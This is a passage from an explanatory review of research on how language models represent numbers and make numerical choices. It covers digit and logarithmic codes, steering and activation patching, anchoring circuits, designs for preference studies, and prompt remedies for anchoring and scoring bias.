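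The hidden states also contained more precise information. In seven small open models, a classifier trained on these states identified the larger of two numbers in different notations, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580, 94% to 99% of the time. When Yuchi and colleagues asked the models which number was larger, the models were right only 50% to 70% of the time, although they made no mistakes when both numbers were in the same notation. A hidden state can therefore contain information that the model's answer doesn't reflect.

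### Digits and repeating patterns

A smooth number line cannot explain some of the mistakes models make. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, asked Llama 3 8B to compare numbers below 1,000 that differed in one digit. If the model relied on compressed representations of magnitude, it should have made the most errors when the units digit differed, because those numbers are closest. Instead, it made the most errors when the hundreds digit differed (8% of comparisons), compared with 6% for the units digit and 3% for the tens digit.

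Levy and Geva proposed that the model represents each digit separately, on a circle where 9 is next to 0. Probes for these circles recovered all the digits of a number 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B, while probes for a single circle representing the whole number succeeded less than 1% of the time. They then altered the position of one digit, for example to turn 375 into 325. The model's output changed to exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases, compared with under 1% for a similar change to a linear magnitude code. The digit code therefore has some influence on the output, but it may not be the only influence.

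With digit circles, the distance between neighbouring amounts depends instead on how many digits change. Going from 98 to 99 moves only the units digit, by a tenth of a turn. Going from 99 to 100 moves all three digits by that much, if 99 is treated as 099. If the circles are the same size, the second step is √3, or about 1.7, times as long as the first. The step from 199 to 200 is equally long, so a jump caused by this code should appear at $200 as well as at $100.

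Other researchers describe the same kind of structure as a set of waves. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025), Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues built probes from sine waves and tested them on numbers in ordinary sentences, such as recipes and medical notes. The probes identified the exact number more than 90% of the time at most layers of six models. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) had reported nearly perfect results for embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens as they enter the first layer, but found an exception in OLMo 2 32B.

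A wave that repeats every ten numbers has the same value at every multiple of 10, so a model could use it to recognise round numbers. However, the presence of such a wave is weak evidence that a model can tell round numbers from others. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of every language model they examined, but the same periods appear in simple counts of how often each number occurs in text. A small model with an older design had a stronger wave of period 10 than a modern one of similar size, yet a linear probe could not recover the last digit from the older model at all.

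An early study gives more direct evidence that round numbers don't fit a smooth logarithmic scale. In *Exploring Internal Numeracy in Language Models*, Wennberg and Henter (2024) plotted the embeddings of the numbers up to 100 in ALBERT, a family of models from 2020. Larger numbers bunched together, as expected under compression, but round numbers lay nearer the middle of the plot, and 100 stood out most.

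### An attempt to reconcile the accounts

In a study of Weber's law, Cacioli tried to settle the dispute with methods from experimental psychology. The main models were Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, with Qwen2.5 7B added later. Cacioli placed each of 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 in five different sentences, averaged the hidden states for each number and measured the distances between all 325 pairs.

Logarithmic distance fitted better than ordinary distance at all 16 layers in the upper half of both main models. In Llama, its rank correlation with the measured distances was 0.93 to 0.96 at the best layers, compared with 0.51 to 0.69 for ordinary distance. Qwen showed the same pattern with a looser fit. Cacioli also separated magnitude from the length of the numeral. Logarithmic magnitude explained 55% to 63% of the variation in the distances, and digit count explained 8% to 15%.

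These percentages support a mainly logarithmic layout with a smaller effect of digit count, but they do not rule out Levy and Geva's account. Digit count is the length of a number, whereas their circles represent which digits it contains. Cacioli's numbers were also poorly suited to finding digit codes, since 16 of the 17 numbers from 10 upwards end in 0. A hidden state in these models contains thousands of values, so it could hold both a rough magnitude and exact digits.

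The set also contains no numbers above 10 that are close together, so it can't show what happens between 99 and 100. In *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, Cacioli reported extra gaps at 10 and 100, which are more direct evidence.

The layout of number representations can also change with the task. In *The Representational Geometry of Number*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) studied how a version of Qwen2.5 trained on mathematics represents the numbers 1 to 9. The larger numbers were compressed in sentences about one number being greater than another, but not in sentences about one being smaller. Experimenters should therefore take hidden states from the actual decision prompt.

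Cacioli tested whether three models could tell which of two quantities was larger when at least one was written in an unusual form, such as "three dozen" against "twenty-eight". Llama was right 75% of the time when the quantities differed by 5% and 89% when one was three times the other. Its estimated Weber fraction was 0.20, similar to people's, but the interval was wide (0.04 to 0.36). Qwen's accuracy also depended on the ratio, while Mistral's followed the absolute difference more closely. All three models' hidden states were laid out logarithmically, so this layout did not determine how they compared quantities.

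When numbers were written in digits, as fees and payments usually are, Llama and Qwen told them apart correctly 99.9% of the time. Mistral was right 50% of the time because it favoured one answer position.

Cacioli also tested cause and effect by shifting hidden states along the direction that best predicted logarithmic magnitude. At layer 5 of Llama, this changed the probability of an answer by 2.8 percentage points on average, about four times as much as a shift in a random direction. At layer 23, where the logarithmic layout was clearest, the shift had barely more effect than a random one. The direction is uncertain, because with 4,096 values per hidden state and only 26 numbers, many directions fit perfectly. The model may also use magnitude at layer 23 in a way that a shift along one direction does not affect.

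### Whether compression can cause a flip at $100

A logarithm is smooth at $100, so the steps from $98 to $99, $99 to $100 and $100 to $101 are almost equal. For the margin to move by 0.8 between $99 and $100, b would have to be about 80, but then the margin would also move by about 0.8 at each neighbouring dollar. Compression can explain why a model hardly reacts to the difference between $1,000 and $1,010, but not why its choice changes at a round number.

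Extra distance at digit boundaries could contribute to such a flip if the choice depends on it. Suppose the payment curve has b = 2 and a smooth switch point of $120, and a third digit adds 0.8 to the margin. The model then accepts 40% of the time at $99 and 61% at $100, so its choice flips at $100 instead of $120. If the extra distance has the same effect at every new digit, similar jumps should appear at $10 and $1,000 when the model is close to indifferent there, whereas a learned cutoff at $100 would not produce them.

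### Comparing the curves

The experimenter can test for these patterns by fitting the choice curve twice, once with the log odds as a straight line in x and once as a straight line in ln x. Each version has two parameters, so neither fits better just because it is more flexible. The amounts need to cover a wide range. The table compares the payment curve from the start of this section with a straight line in x that has the same slope at $100:

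| Payment | Log odds follow ln x | Log odds follow x |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 1% | 14% |
| $33 | 10% | 21% |
| $90 | 45% | 45% |
| $110 | 55% | 55% |
| $200 | 80% | 88% |
| $300 | 90% | 98% |

Between $90 and $110 the curves are nearly identical, so a dense scan around the switch point cannot distinguish them. One solution is to fit both curves to amounts between $50 and $200 and use them to predict the choices at $10, $20, $300 and $500. The better curve is the one that gives the observed choices the higher probability. If both predict badly, the preference may be smooth but have some other shape.

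The experimenter next checks what the better curve leaves unexplained at $10, $100 and $1,000. A lasting step at $100 affects every larger amount and can bend the fitted curve, so it is safer to compare the change in log odds from $99 to $100 with the changes at neighbouring dollars, such as $97 to $98 and $101 to $102. A poorly chosen smooth curve would be wrong by similar amounts at all of these steps, whereas a boundary effect would appear only between $99 and $100. If the experimenter can see only the model's choices, about 95 runs at each amount give an 80% chance of detecting a jump from 40% to 61%.

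A jump of similar size at all three boundaries, with none at $200, would suggest that the number of digits matters. It would not show whether the cause is extra distance in the hidden states or the written numeral, so the experimenter should repeat the scan with the amounts written in words.

When the model seems insensitive to differences between large amounts, the experimenter can also ask it which of two payments is larger. If it always picks $1,010 over $1,000 but accepts both equally often, it can still tell the amounts apart, so compression has not erased the difference. The difference has little effect on its decision, as it would for a person who does not care about $10 in $1,000.

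## Tracing the effect inside an open model

A prompt test can show that a choice depends on the number of digits in a fee or on a price planted in the prompt, but not how the model gets from the fee or price to its answer. If the developer has published the model's weights, the experimenter can read the model's hidden states as it produces its answer, change them and see whether the choice changes.

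Tracing the effect inside a model is useful because two models can make the same choices in different ways. Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026), in *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models*, had four open models play 144 simple two-player games. The base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 made the same choice in 555 of 576 prompts. In both versions, a probe could predict from the hidden states which action the payoffs favoured. But the strength of this internal signal helped predict the choice only in the tuned version, once the researchers controlled for the payoffs. When they strengthened the signal, both versions leaned further towards the favoured action, at least in games where that action was better whatever the opponent did.

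Information can therefore be present in a model without influencing its choices much, and a researcher may still be able to change a choice by amplifying that information. Researchers use different tools to test these possibilities. In the table, a direction is a fixed pattern of change across the values that make up a hidden state.

| Tool | What the researcher does | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
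| Prompt-field attribution | Removes parts of the prompt in every combination and compares the answers' probabilities | How much each part of the prompt affects the output |
| Probe | Predicts a quantity, such as the fee, from a hidden state | Whether the information is present |
| Steering | Adds a direction to a hidden state at various strengths | Whether that direction can change the answer |
| Activation patching | Replaces an internal value with the value from another prompt | Whether the difference between the prompts passes through that place |
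| Circuit localization | Ranks the model's components or connections, keeps the top ones and tests how much of the effect they reproduce | Which parts carry the effect |

### Removing parts of the prompt

Prompt-field attribution uses only the model's output probabilities, so the evidence it gives falls between prompt tests and internal evidence. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) applied it to six small, older models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2 7B. The prompts followed Tversky and Kahneman's wheel-of-fortune experiment and had four fields: the scene, the higher-or-lower question, the request for an estimate and the anchor. Valencia-Clavijo ran all 16 combinations of fields and, for each answer from 0% to 100%, calculated how much adding the anchor changed that answer's log probability. The anchor's contribution is the average of these changes.

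Each model answered five questions with the anchors 10 and 65, then each again with a different pair. This gave ten comparisons of a high anchor with a low one per model, not counting the original question about African countries. The expected answer was higher after the high anchor in 58 of the 60 comparisons, according to the paper's results table, but the anchor's contribution was smaller in 20 of them. The mismatch was clearest in GPT-Neo-125M, where the expected answer rose by 4 to 11 percentage points in all ten comparisons but the anchor's contribution fell in eight.

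The anchor must still have raised the answers, since it was the only difference between the two prompts and the method involves no random sampling. The mismatch arises because the contribution is an average over all 101 answers, most of them improbable. If an anchor doubles the probability of each answer in the higher half and halves that of each answer in the lower half, the average log probability stays about the same even though the expected answer rises. A better measure for a decision would be the anchor's effect on the logit margin between accepting and refusing.

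Removing fields also creates prompts that no user would write, such as a question that ends "larger or smaller than ?". Valencia-Clavijo points out that the method does not reveal the mechanism inside the model.

### Pain that a probe can read

Bianco and Shiller trained probes on the first 16 of Gemma 2 9B's 42 layers to study the model as it played the game of points against pain. The best probe at the last token of the prompt explained 80% of the variation in the stated pain level, which ranged from 1 to 10. Other probes distinguished pain from pleasure perfectly, even in the first layer.

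These scores probably overstate what the model represents, because Bianco and Shiller scored the probes on the same prompts they had fitted them to. With only ten pain levels to predict, a regression could fit well partly by chance. Telling pain from pleasure is also trivial, since each prompt contains one of the two words. A working word counter should therefore get a perfect score of 1, but the researchers report that theirs scored only 0.74, where 0.5 is chance.

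The probe could detect the pain intensity, but intensity had no visible effect on the model's choices. The model never chose the painful option in 500 runs with numeric pain levels, and chose it only twice in 400 runs with pain levels described in words. Intensity might still have affected the logit margin without changing the choice, but Bianco and Shiller report average margins, not how the margin changed with the stated pain.

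They then tested whether they could steer the choice. They calculated the direction from the average hidden state for pain prompts to the average for pleasure prompts, and added it at the last token in layer 15. The table shows the average margin in favour of option 2, which gives one point fewer than option 3 but avoids the pain. The last column converts the margin into the share of choices between 2 and 3 that would go to option 2 at temperature 1.

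| Steering | Margin for 2 over 3 | Share choosing 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 units towards pain | −0.31 | 42% |
| None | 1.25 | 78% |
| 200 units towards pleasure | 2.19 | 90% |

Strong steering towards pain changed the favoured answer, but steering by one or two units did almost nothing. Nearly all the reported margins are multiples of 1/16, so rounding may have hidden very small effects. The unsteered margin also fits poorly with the behavioural test, since it implies the model would take the painful option in about a fifth of runs.

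Pushing this signal towards pain made the model favour option 3, which is surprising because a model that used the signal to measure how bad option 3 would be should have avoided it more. In layer 13, the same kind of steering had the opposite effect. When Bianco and Shiller removed the direction in layer 15, the margin fell only from 1.25 to 1.125, and replacing the hidden state with the average for pain or pleasure prompts changed nothing. The experiment shows that the model contains information about pain and that extreme steering can change its choice, but there is little evidence that the model normally uses this direction to decide.

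### Steering within the natural range

*Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) explains that strong steering can mislead because it can push a hidden state far outside its range on ordinary prompts and trigger computations that the model normally never performs.

Che and Li re-examined a feature of Gemma 2 2B that tends to be active when a question concerns a person, film or other item the model lacks information about. Earlier researchers had steered this feature and made the model decline to answer much more often. Che and Li reproduced the effect on 400 questions, where steering raised the share the model declined to answer from 33% to 79%. They then set the feature, at the name in the question, to a high value that still occurs naturally. This raised the share by only 1.5 percentage points, which is within the range expected by chance. Setting it at the same place to the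 extreme value reached by steering raised the share by 12 points.

Their alternative is to swap natural values between pairs of matched prompts, one that tends to produce the behaviour and one that does not. Installation copies the feature's value from the first prompt into the run on the second, and removal does the reverse. The result is a share of the natural difference:

share carried = change caused by the swap / difference between the two prompts without a swap

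Installing the feature reproduced 12% of the difference and removing it eliminated 7%, but neither effect was statistically significant. The two tests can also give different results, as they did for a similar direction in Llama 3.1 8B, where installing the direction reproduced 89% of the difference but removing it eliminated only 7%. Setting that direction to its natural value was almost enough to produce the behaviour, yet the model hardly depended on it, perhaps because other parts of the model carried the same information.

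The experiment closest to moving a model's natural switch point used steering. In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026) offered Llama 3.3 70B either 50 tokens for certain or a 50% chance of a prize, which they varied from 10 to 180 tokens. Someone indifferent to risk would switch to the gamble at 100 tokens, but the model switched at about 125. Boosting two features related to risk lowered the switch point to about 75, and a stronger boost lowered it to between 65 and 70. Prompting gave the researchers less control. Calling the agent "barely risky" had no effect, while calling it "slightly risky" lowered the switch point to between 20 and 25.

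This shows that boosting certain features inside a model can gradually move its switch point, but not why the model normally switches at about 125 tokens. The boosted features were not among the ten most active in the ordinary lottery prompts, so the usual switch point may depend on something else. Researchers could test this by swapping the features' natural values between a prompt offering 120 tokens and one offering 130, then checking whether the model's choice changes.

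### One neuron and the number 17

The most detailed study of a numerical choice uses Huang and Liu's number-picking task. They searched Qwen3-4B for single neurons that strongly influence which number the model picks. When they set one neuron in layer 29 to zero, the share of replies that were 17 rose from 2% to 77% for picks between 1 and 40. They measured this on 16 wordings they had not used to find the neuron, although the range of numbers was the same. In two related models, zeroing a single neuron raised the share from 0% to 69% and from 15% to 95%. A hundred random neurons with output weights of similar size had almost no effect. The search did not find a suitable neuron in Qwen3-14B or gpt-oss-20B, so such a neuron may not exist in every model.

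Huang and Liu then traced the effect of a smaller edit from one digit to the next. Without the edit, the model answered 17 when asked for an integer between 1 and 30. The researchers added a fixed amount to the same neuron's value just before the answer and stopped editing before the model processed the answer's first digit. The model still wrote 1, but followed it with 5 instead of 7.

The edit could affect the second digit because a model stores information from earlier tokens and reads it at each later step. When Huang and Liu replaced part of this stored information in two layers with values from the unedited run, the answer returned to 17. The replacement undid about 68% of the edit's effect on the margin between 7 and 5. For a flip at $100, the cause may therefore be a hidden state from before the answer, even when the first token looks normal.

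They had chosen this prompt because its answer switched. It was unusually close to a tie, with the model giving 17 a probability of 60% and 15 a probability of 40% before the edit. The same edit shifted the odds from 17 towards 15 on all 18 prompts, but the most probable number changed only on this one. The table compares this prompt with two later wordings. The margin is the log odds of 7 against 5 as the second digit, after the shared first digit.

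| Prompt | Margin before | Change | Margin after | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected prompt | 0.39 | −0.42 | −0.03 | 17 becomes 15 |
| Later wording, edit 5% stronger | 10.93 | −0.36 | 10.57 | stays 17 |
| Later wording, original edit | 5.85 | −0.42 | 5.44 | stays 17 |

The edit had nearly the same effect on the log odds in all three prompts, but it changed the answer only in the first. An experimenter who recorded only the answers would conclude that the edit had failed on the other two. Similarly, the anchor changed the decision to buy the lamp only at prices near the model's valuation.

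The reverse mistake is to conclude that a part of the model caused the flip because replacing its output restores the original choice. This is weak evidence because the margin in the edited run was only 0.03 below zero, so even a small increase restored 17. Replacing the output of one attention head, a unit that moves information between tokens, raised the margin by 0.15. Replacing the outputs of the other 31 heads in the same layer together raised it by only 0.03, but that was also just enough to restore the answer.

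The neuron also explains little of the model's natural behaviour. Huang and Liu compared ordinary requests for a number with requests for a random one. Copying the neuron's value from one prompt into the other did not move the second prompt's probabilities closer to the first's. Copying the layer's whole hidden state closed 42% of the gap in Qwen3-4B, by their measure. They leave open where the preference for 17 comes from and which circuit produces it.

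### Pathways that carry an anchor

In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman looked for the circuit behind a naturally occurring anchoring effect. They converted 100 questions from *The Open Anchoring Quest Dataset* into multiple-choice questions with nine answers, including the correct value, a low anchor and a high anchor. A sentence about a slot machine introduced the anchor. The control prompt used the same sentence but replaced the number with a string of Xs of the same token length.

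They measured anchoring by a logit margin:

m = logit(correct answer) − logit(answer equal to the anchor)

The anchor lowered this margin on average in all four models, which were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The average drop ranged from 0.12 for base Llama after low anchors to 7.10 for instruction-tuned Qwen after high anchors.

Testing every connection by patching would take too long, so the researchers estimated the effects. They multiplied the change in each internal value between the control and anchored prompts by the margin's sensitivity to that value. They then kept the highest-ranked parts at their values from the control run and set everything else to its values from the anchored run. If this brings the margin back to its control level, the kept parts are enough to carry the effect:

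recovery = (m with the parts kept − m with nothing kept) / (m in the control run − m with nothing kept)

The recovery score averages this share over circuits of different sizes. It was 0.915 to 0.971 for connections between components, ranked by the most reliable method, and 0.361 to 0.714 for single components. Random sets of connections scored about 0.25 to 0.33. The researchers conclude that anchoring is better understood through pathways than through a few biased components. Connections score higher partly because they can be selected one by one, whereas keeping a component means keeping everything it sends.

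Low and high anchors affected the margin through nearly the same layers. In each model, the layers' shares of the total effect under the two anchors had a correlation above 0.99. About two thirds of the top 5% of connections were the same for both. A circuit found with low anchors also worked well for high ones, and vice versa, with recovery scores of at least 0.93. The pathways lay mostly in the earlier layers in Llama, in line with the SynAnchors result for that model, but in the middle and later layers in Qwen.

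The shared pathways could also reflect simple repetition. The anchor was always one of the nine answers, so the model might recognise the number and favour the matching letter, whether the number is high or low. The researchers checked that the drop in the margin correlated with a shift in the expected answer, but the correlations ranged from 0.18 to 0.75. A direct test would leave the anchor's value out of the answers. If the model still favoured higher values after a high anchor, repetition could not be the cause.

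These circuits may also not apply to a choice between two options. When the researchers offered only two answers, Qwen's tuned version moved in the expected direction after both anchors on 2% of the questions, compared with 66% when it had nine answers. Circuits can also differ between versions of one model. In Qwen's base version, the top 5% of its own connections recovered 92% of the effect of low anchors, but the top connections from the tuned version recovered only 29%. An experimenter should therefore look for the circuit using the exact model and prompt that produced the flip.

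### Tracing a flip at $100

No published study appears to have found the circuit behind a natural flip at a round amount. Existing studies traced the influence of an anchor, the effects of artificial edits, and a choice that hardly varied with the amount. Their methods still suggest how to study such a flip.

In the version of the invented model where any three-digit fee lowers the margin by an extra 0.8, the margin for accepting is 0.8 at $99 and −0.2 at $100. The usual drop per dollar accounts for 0.2 of that 1.0 difference. The experimenter can start by patching the hidden state at the fee. In a model like Llama 3.1, 99 and 100 are one token each, so all the positions in the two prompts match. In Qwen, 100 takes one more token than 99, so the experimenter has to decide which positions correspond.

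The experimenter copies the hidden state of the fee's token from the $100 run into the $99 run, one layer at a time. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) describes this kind of layer sweep as a way to find where a model computes information that affects its behaviour. In the earliest layers, the patch amounts to changing the fee to $100, so the margin should fall to about −0.2. In the last layers, it should have no effect, because the rest of the network has already used the fee. The results from the layers in between show where the network uses it.

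This locates the influence of the fee but doesn't identify what about $100 matters, because the whole hidden state contains everything the model represents about the number. The experimenter therefore needs a candidate feature, such as a direction that separates two-digit from three-digit numbers, fitted on other prompts. Suppose the swaps give these results:

| Run | Margin without the swap | Margin with the swap |
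|---|---|---|
| $99, with the feature's value from $100 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| $100, with the feature's value from $99 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| $90, with the feature's value from $100 | 2.6 | 1.8 |

Adding the feature at $99 and removing it at $100 each account for 80% of the difference in margin between the two fees, which is all of the extra drop. Adding it at $90 has the same effect on the margin, but the model still accepts the fee. As a control, the experimenter should also swap the feature between $98 and $99, which should change almost nothing. Changing a random direction by the same amount as the feature provides another control.

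Changing the currency would then help identify what the feature represents. At the earlier exchange rate of €0.93 to the dollar, a feature for three-digit numerals should change between €99 and €100, while a feature for a rule about $100 should change between €92 and €93. If the choice flips at €93 but the feature changes only at €100, the feature cannot explain the flip, even if it can steer the model strongly.

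## Collecting choices that depend less on the numbers shown

Tracing a flip inside a model explains one choice in one prompt. To learn what the model prefers in general, a researcher needs many choices, collected so that no single numeral, phrase or position can determine the result.

### A design for the appointment study

Suppose a first pass has placed the invented model's switch point for a two-hour wait between $50 and $150. A fuller study could then look like this:

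| Part of the design | In the appointment study | Influence it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Amounts | Four whole-dollar fees drawn at random from each $10 band, leaving out multiples of 5 | Round numbers, gaps between amounts |
| Units | A second set of whole-euro fees covering the same range of value | Effects tied to one numeral |
| Wording | Three prompts that state the same facts | Reactions to one phrase |
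| Order | Accepting is option A in half the runs and option B in the other half | Position and label bias |
| Other numbers | Only the length of the wait | Anchors |
| Conversations | A new one for every run | Anchoring on earlier fees and answers |

This gives 40 fees in each of two currencies, three wordings and two orders, or 480 prompts. Ten runs of each make 4,800 calls.

Even without round fees, the numeral can still affect the choice, since $101 has one more digit than $99. The euro fees help because they gain a third digit at a different real value. A researcher who also wants to know whether roundness matters needs a separate set of round fees, because a curve without them cannot show a bump at round numbers.

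Published studies use parts of this design. Buchanan and Foster presented the same grid of investments in a conversational prompt, a compact table and a neutrally worded sentence. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) compares items such as jokes in pairs, using four versions of the instructions and randomizing the order and identifiers of the options.

Examples in the prompt need as much care as the question. Reusens and colleagues added three earlier bookings in which the user chose the more expensive room. The estimated value of club access rose to 6.4 times its previous level for Llama 3.3, 8.5 times for GPT-4o and 10 times for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This increase is not necessarily an error, because an assistant should learn from its user's past choices. But a study of the model's default preference has to leave such examples out.

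### Reporting the whole curve

Some studies report only the amount at which the choice flips. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) studies choices between a smaller reward now and a larger one later, and finds this amount by halving the search range up to 20 times. It also logs every amount tried, which can reveal inconsistent answers.

A halving search can find the wrong switch point near a round number. The earlier version of the invented model refuses $100, accepts $101 and $102, and refuses everything from $104. A search between $0 and $200 tries $100 first, gets a refusal and ends just below $100. A search between $0 and $180 never tries $100 and ends at about $103. A full curve would show both the bump at $100 and the underlying switch point.

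Each option order also needs its own curve, because averaging the two can hide a preference for a letter. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, gave nine models 18 dilemmas, with 20 runs in each order. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered B in all 40 runs. Because B stood for a different option in each order, each option was chosen in half the runs, as expected from a model with no preference. Opus mostly gave the same letter in both orders on 11 of the 18 dilemmas, whereas an indifferent model would do so on about six by chance.

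A weaker position bias can also give misleading results. With the bias of 0.4 from the earlier example, the invented model's choice under greedy decoding flips at $101.50 in one order and at $97.50 in the other. Averaged over both orders, acceptance is 50% at every fee from $98 to $101, which looks like indifference even though the choice flips sharply in each order.

Averaging over wordings can hide a real threshold in the same way. If three wordings produce sharp flips at $90, $100 and $110, the average curve falls by a third at each of those prices and looks like a gradual preference. The researcher should therefore plot each wording separately before combining them.

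The margin of error also has to cover variation from the prompt's wording and the options shown, along with random variation between runs. Cedro and colleagues refitted their curves to 2,000 random resamples of the models' answers. GPT-4o's price for an hour's wait was €5.32, with a standard deviation of €0.30. When the user asked in the first person, the price fell to €2.49. Resampling answers to one prompt cannot reveal the effect of wording, so a report should also give the range across wordings. When Reusens and colleagues drew a new random set of room pairs, some of the estimates for Llama and GPT-4o changed noticeably.

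### Telling the model to resist the anchor

Sometimes the researcher cannot remove a number because the task requires it. Several studies have tried to weaken its influence through the prompt instead.

In an early test, *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (Lou and Sun, 2024) used 62 questions from an online prediction game and ran each 30 times per model. One question asked for the temperature at a beer festival in Ottawa. The prompt gave the previous Sunday's temperature, 68°F, and some versions also included a prediction of 60°F or 76°F from one of the game's experts.

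Lou and Sun tried four remedies on the 12 questions with such predictions. They asked the model to reason step by step (chain-of-thought), to state general principles first, to ignore the prediction, or to review its own answer (reflection). The table gives the average anchoring index, calculated from their published differences.

| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.88 | 0.78 |
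| Chain-of-thought | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Principles first | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Ignore the prediction | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Reflection | 0.87 | 0.80 |

None of the four reliably helped. Following an expert's prediction may be sensible, but not after an instruction to ignore it.

They also showed GPT-4 both predictions at once. On eight questions, the two predictions lay on either side of the answer GPT-4 gave without them, and its new answer was close to its original one. On the other four, the new answer was still far from the original. In one case, GPT-4 answered 6 without a prediction and 10 with both. With chain-of-thought and one prediction at a time, it had answered 9 and 11.7, so 10 is close to their midpoint.

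GPT-4 may have averaged the two predictions. In the Ottawa example, the midpoint of 60 and 76 is 68, the same as the previous Sunday's temperature, so averaging would look like a successful correction. Using two anchors is therefore safe only if they are equally far above and below the answer the model would give without them, which the researcher usually doesn't know. If the appointment prompt mentioned past prices of $60 and $140, they could pull every switch point towards $100.

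Kraishan tested an instruction to restate every number. It lowered the anchoring effect by only 0.015, from an average of 0.163, on a scale where 1 is the full range of answers. With five scenarios, the reduction was not statistically significant (p = 0.057).

Kapetanovic and colleagues consider the most direct safeguard to be leaving irrelevant earlier scores out of the prompt, and the other results support this. Telling the model to ignore a number still leaves that number in the prompt.

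### Reasoning can change the preference

Reasoning did not reliably remove anchoring in these tests or in SynAnchors, and it can also change the preference the researcher is trying to measure. In Cedro and colleagues' study, chain-of-thought lowered Mixtral's price for an hour's wait from €7.95 to €0.55 and GPT-4o's from €5.32 to €3.23. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell only from €11.09 to €10.50. Nothing shows that the prices after reasoning are more accurate.

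Chain-of-thought also changed GPT-4.1's judgments in Kapetanovic and colleagues' labelling task when no earlier label was present. Its accuracy fell from 76% to 68% on messages that an older classifier had labelled correctly, but rose from 22% to 37% on those the classifier had mislabelled.

Won and colleagues found that, with reasoning off, Opus gave the same letter in both orders on 61% of dilemmas in Anthropic's command-line program and on 39% through the direct programming interface. With reasoning on, it did so on 22%. Their measure of how one-sided its choices were rose from 0.34 in the command-line program to 0.66 through the programming interface, and was 0.64 with reasoning on. They do not treat the result with reasoning as the model's true preference.

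To predict how a deployed assistant will behave, a researcher should use the assistant's program and reasoning setting. Kraishan also recommends recording how many reasoning tokens each run used, because a higher limit does not always produce more reasoning.

### Asking for several estimates

Another remedy is to ask the model for several estimates and average them, so that the result depends less on any one number. In his November 2026 study, Jhang asked for five estimates in one reply, each with a weight, and calculated their weighted mean.

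One question described a keen hiker who records birds and asked how likely he was to drive a lorry for a living and belong to a birdwatching club. GPT-6.1-Sol gave 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with weights of 0.15, 0.30, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10. The weighted mean is 1.925%, and the model's direct answer was 2%.

The five-estimate format did not help consistently. In the anchoring tests described earlier, it helped Qwen3-8B but not gpt-oss-120B. Jhang also preregistered 45 tests of several biases, not all of which compared the two formats. Eleven showed a reliable effect in one direction, but only one of these effects was clearly larger than the minimum Jhang had set as important. In that test, gpt-oss-120B was told that an event had happened and then asked for its probability. Its answers were 10.7 percentage points further from 100% when it gave five estimates.

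Jhang then separated the effect of asking for several estimates from the effect of asking for weights. Four models solved probability problems that combined a base rate with new evidence. They also answered questions that stated the same facts as either success rates or failure rates, a difference that should not change the answers. All figures are in percentage points.

| Format | Error on probability problems | Gap between success and failure wordings |
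|---|---|---|
| One direct estimate | 5.05 | 9.22 |
| Step-by-step arithmetic | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| Several estimates, no weights | 7.75 | 0.16 |
| Several estimates with weights | 10.51 | 4.04 |

Asking for several estimates nearly removed the effect of wording but made the probability answers worse. Asking for weights as well made both results worse than asking for several estimates alone. The weighted averaging itself was not the cause, because ignoring the weights in the same replies changed the error on the probability problems by only 0.05 points.

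A related experiment replaced the answer scale of 0 to 100 with one of 0 to 13 or 0 to 15. When the problems stated percentages, the share of replies that repeated a number from the prompt fell from 31% to below 2%, but the average error rose by nearly 7 points, so replies that copy fewer numbers are not necessarily more accurate.

Unlike these tasks, pricing two hours of a user's time has no correct answer, so accuracy cannot show whether asking for five prices is better than asking for one. The five prices also come from a single reply, so the first may anchor the rest.

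### Correcting for a model's favourite numbers

When the model's answer is itself a number, such as a grade, some scores may be more probable whatever the text. Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, measure this tendency and subtract part of it:

1. They ask the model for a random number on the grading scale, using ten different prompts. In the task-specific version, the grading instructions come first.
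2. They average the probability of each score y over these prompts. The result is P_random(y).
3. They compare it with an even spread U(y) to get a correction, B(y) = ln U(y) − ln P_random(y). It is negative for scores the model favours and positive for those it avoids.
4. When the model grades a text, they add λ × B(y) to the logit of each score and recalculate the probabilities. The factor λ sets the strength of the correction.
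5. They multiply each score by its new probability and add up the results to get the final grade.

Suppose a model grades from 1 to 5 and, when asked for a random number, gives 5 a probability of 0.40 and each other score 0.15. An even spread would give each score 0.20, so B is −0.69 for 5 and 0.29 for the others. If the model is split evenly between 4 and 5 on a text, the uncorrected grade is 4.5. With λ = 1, the correction lowers the probability of 5 from 0.50 to 0.27 and the grade to 4.27.

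Asato and colleagues tested the method on five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The table gives the average rank correlation with human scores, multiplied by 100. The last column shows results for an older method that measures the bias on an empty input such as "N/A".

| Task | No correction | Random numbers | Random numbers after task instructions | Empty input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
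| Similarity of two sentences | 61.9 | 65.0 | 71.5 | 68.1 |
| Relatedness of two sentences | 56.3 | 58.1 | 61.7 | 62.8 |
| Coherence of summaries | 34.4 | 35.0 | 38.0 | 36.8 |
| Helpfulness of replies | 13.0 | 14.4 | 13.8 | 15.6 |

The largest gain, on sentence similarity, came mostly from Llama 3.1 8B, which improved from 7.5 to 47.0. The other four models gained about two points on average.

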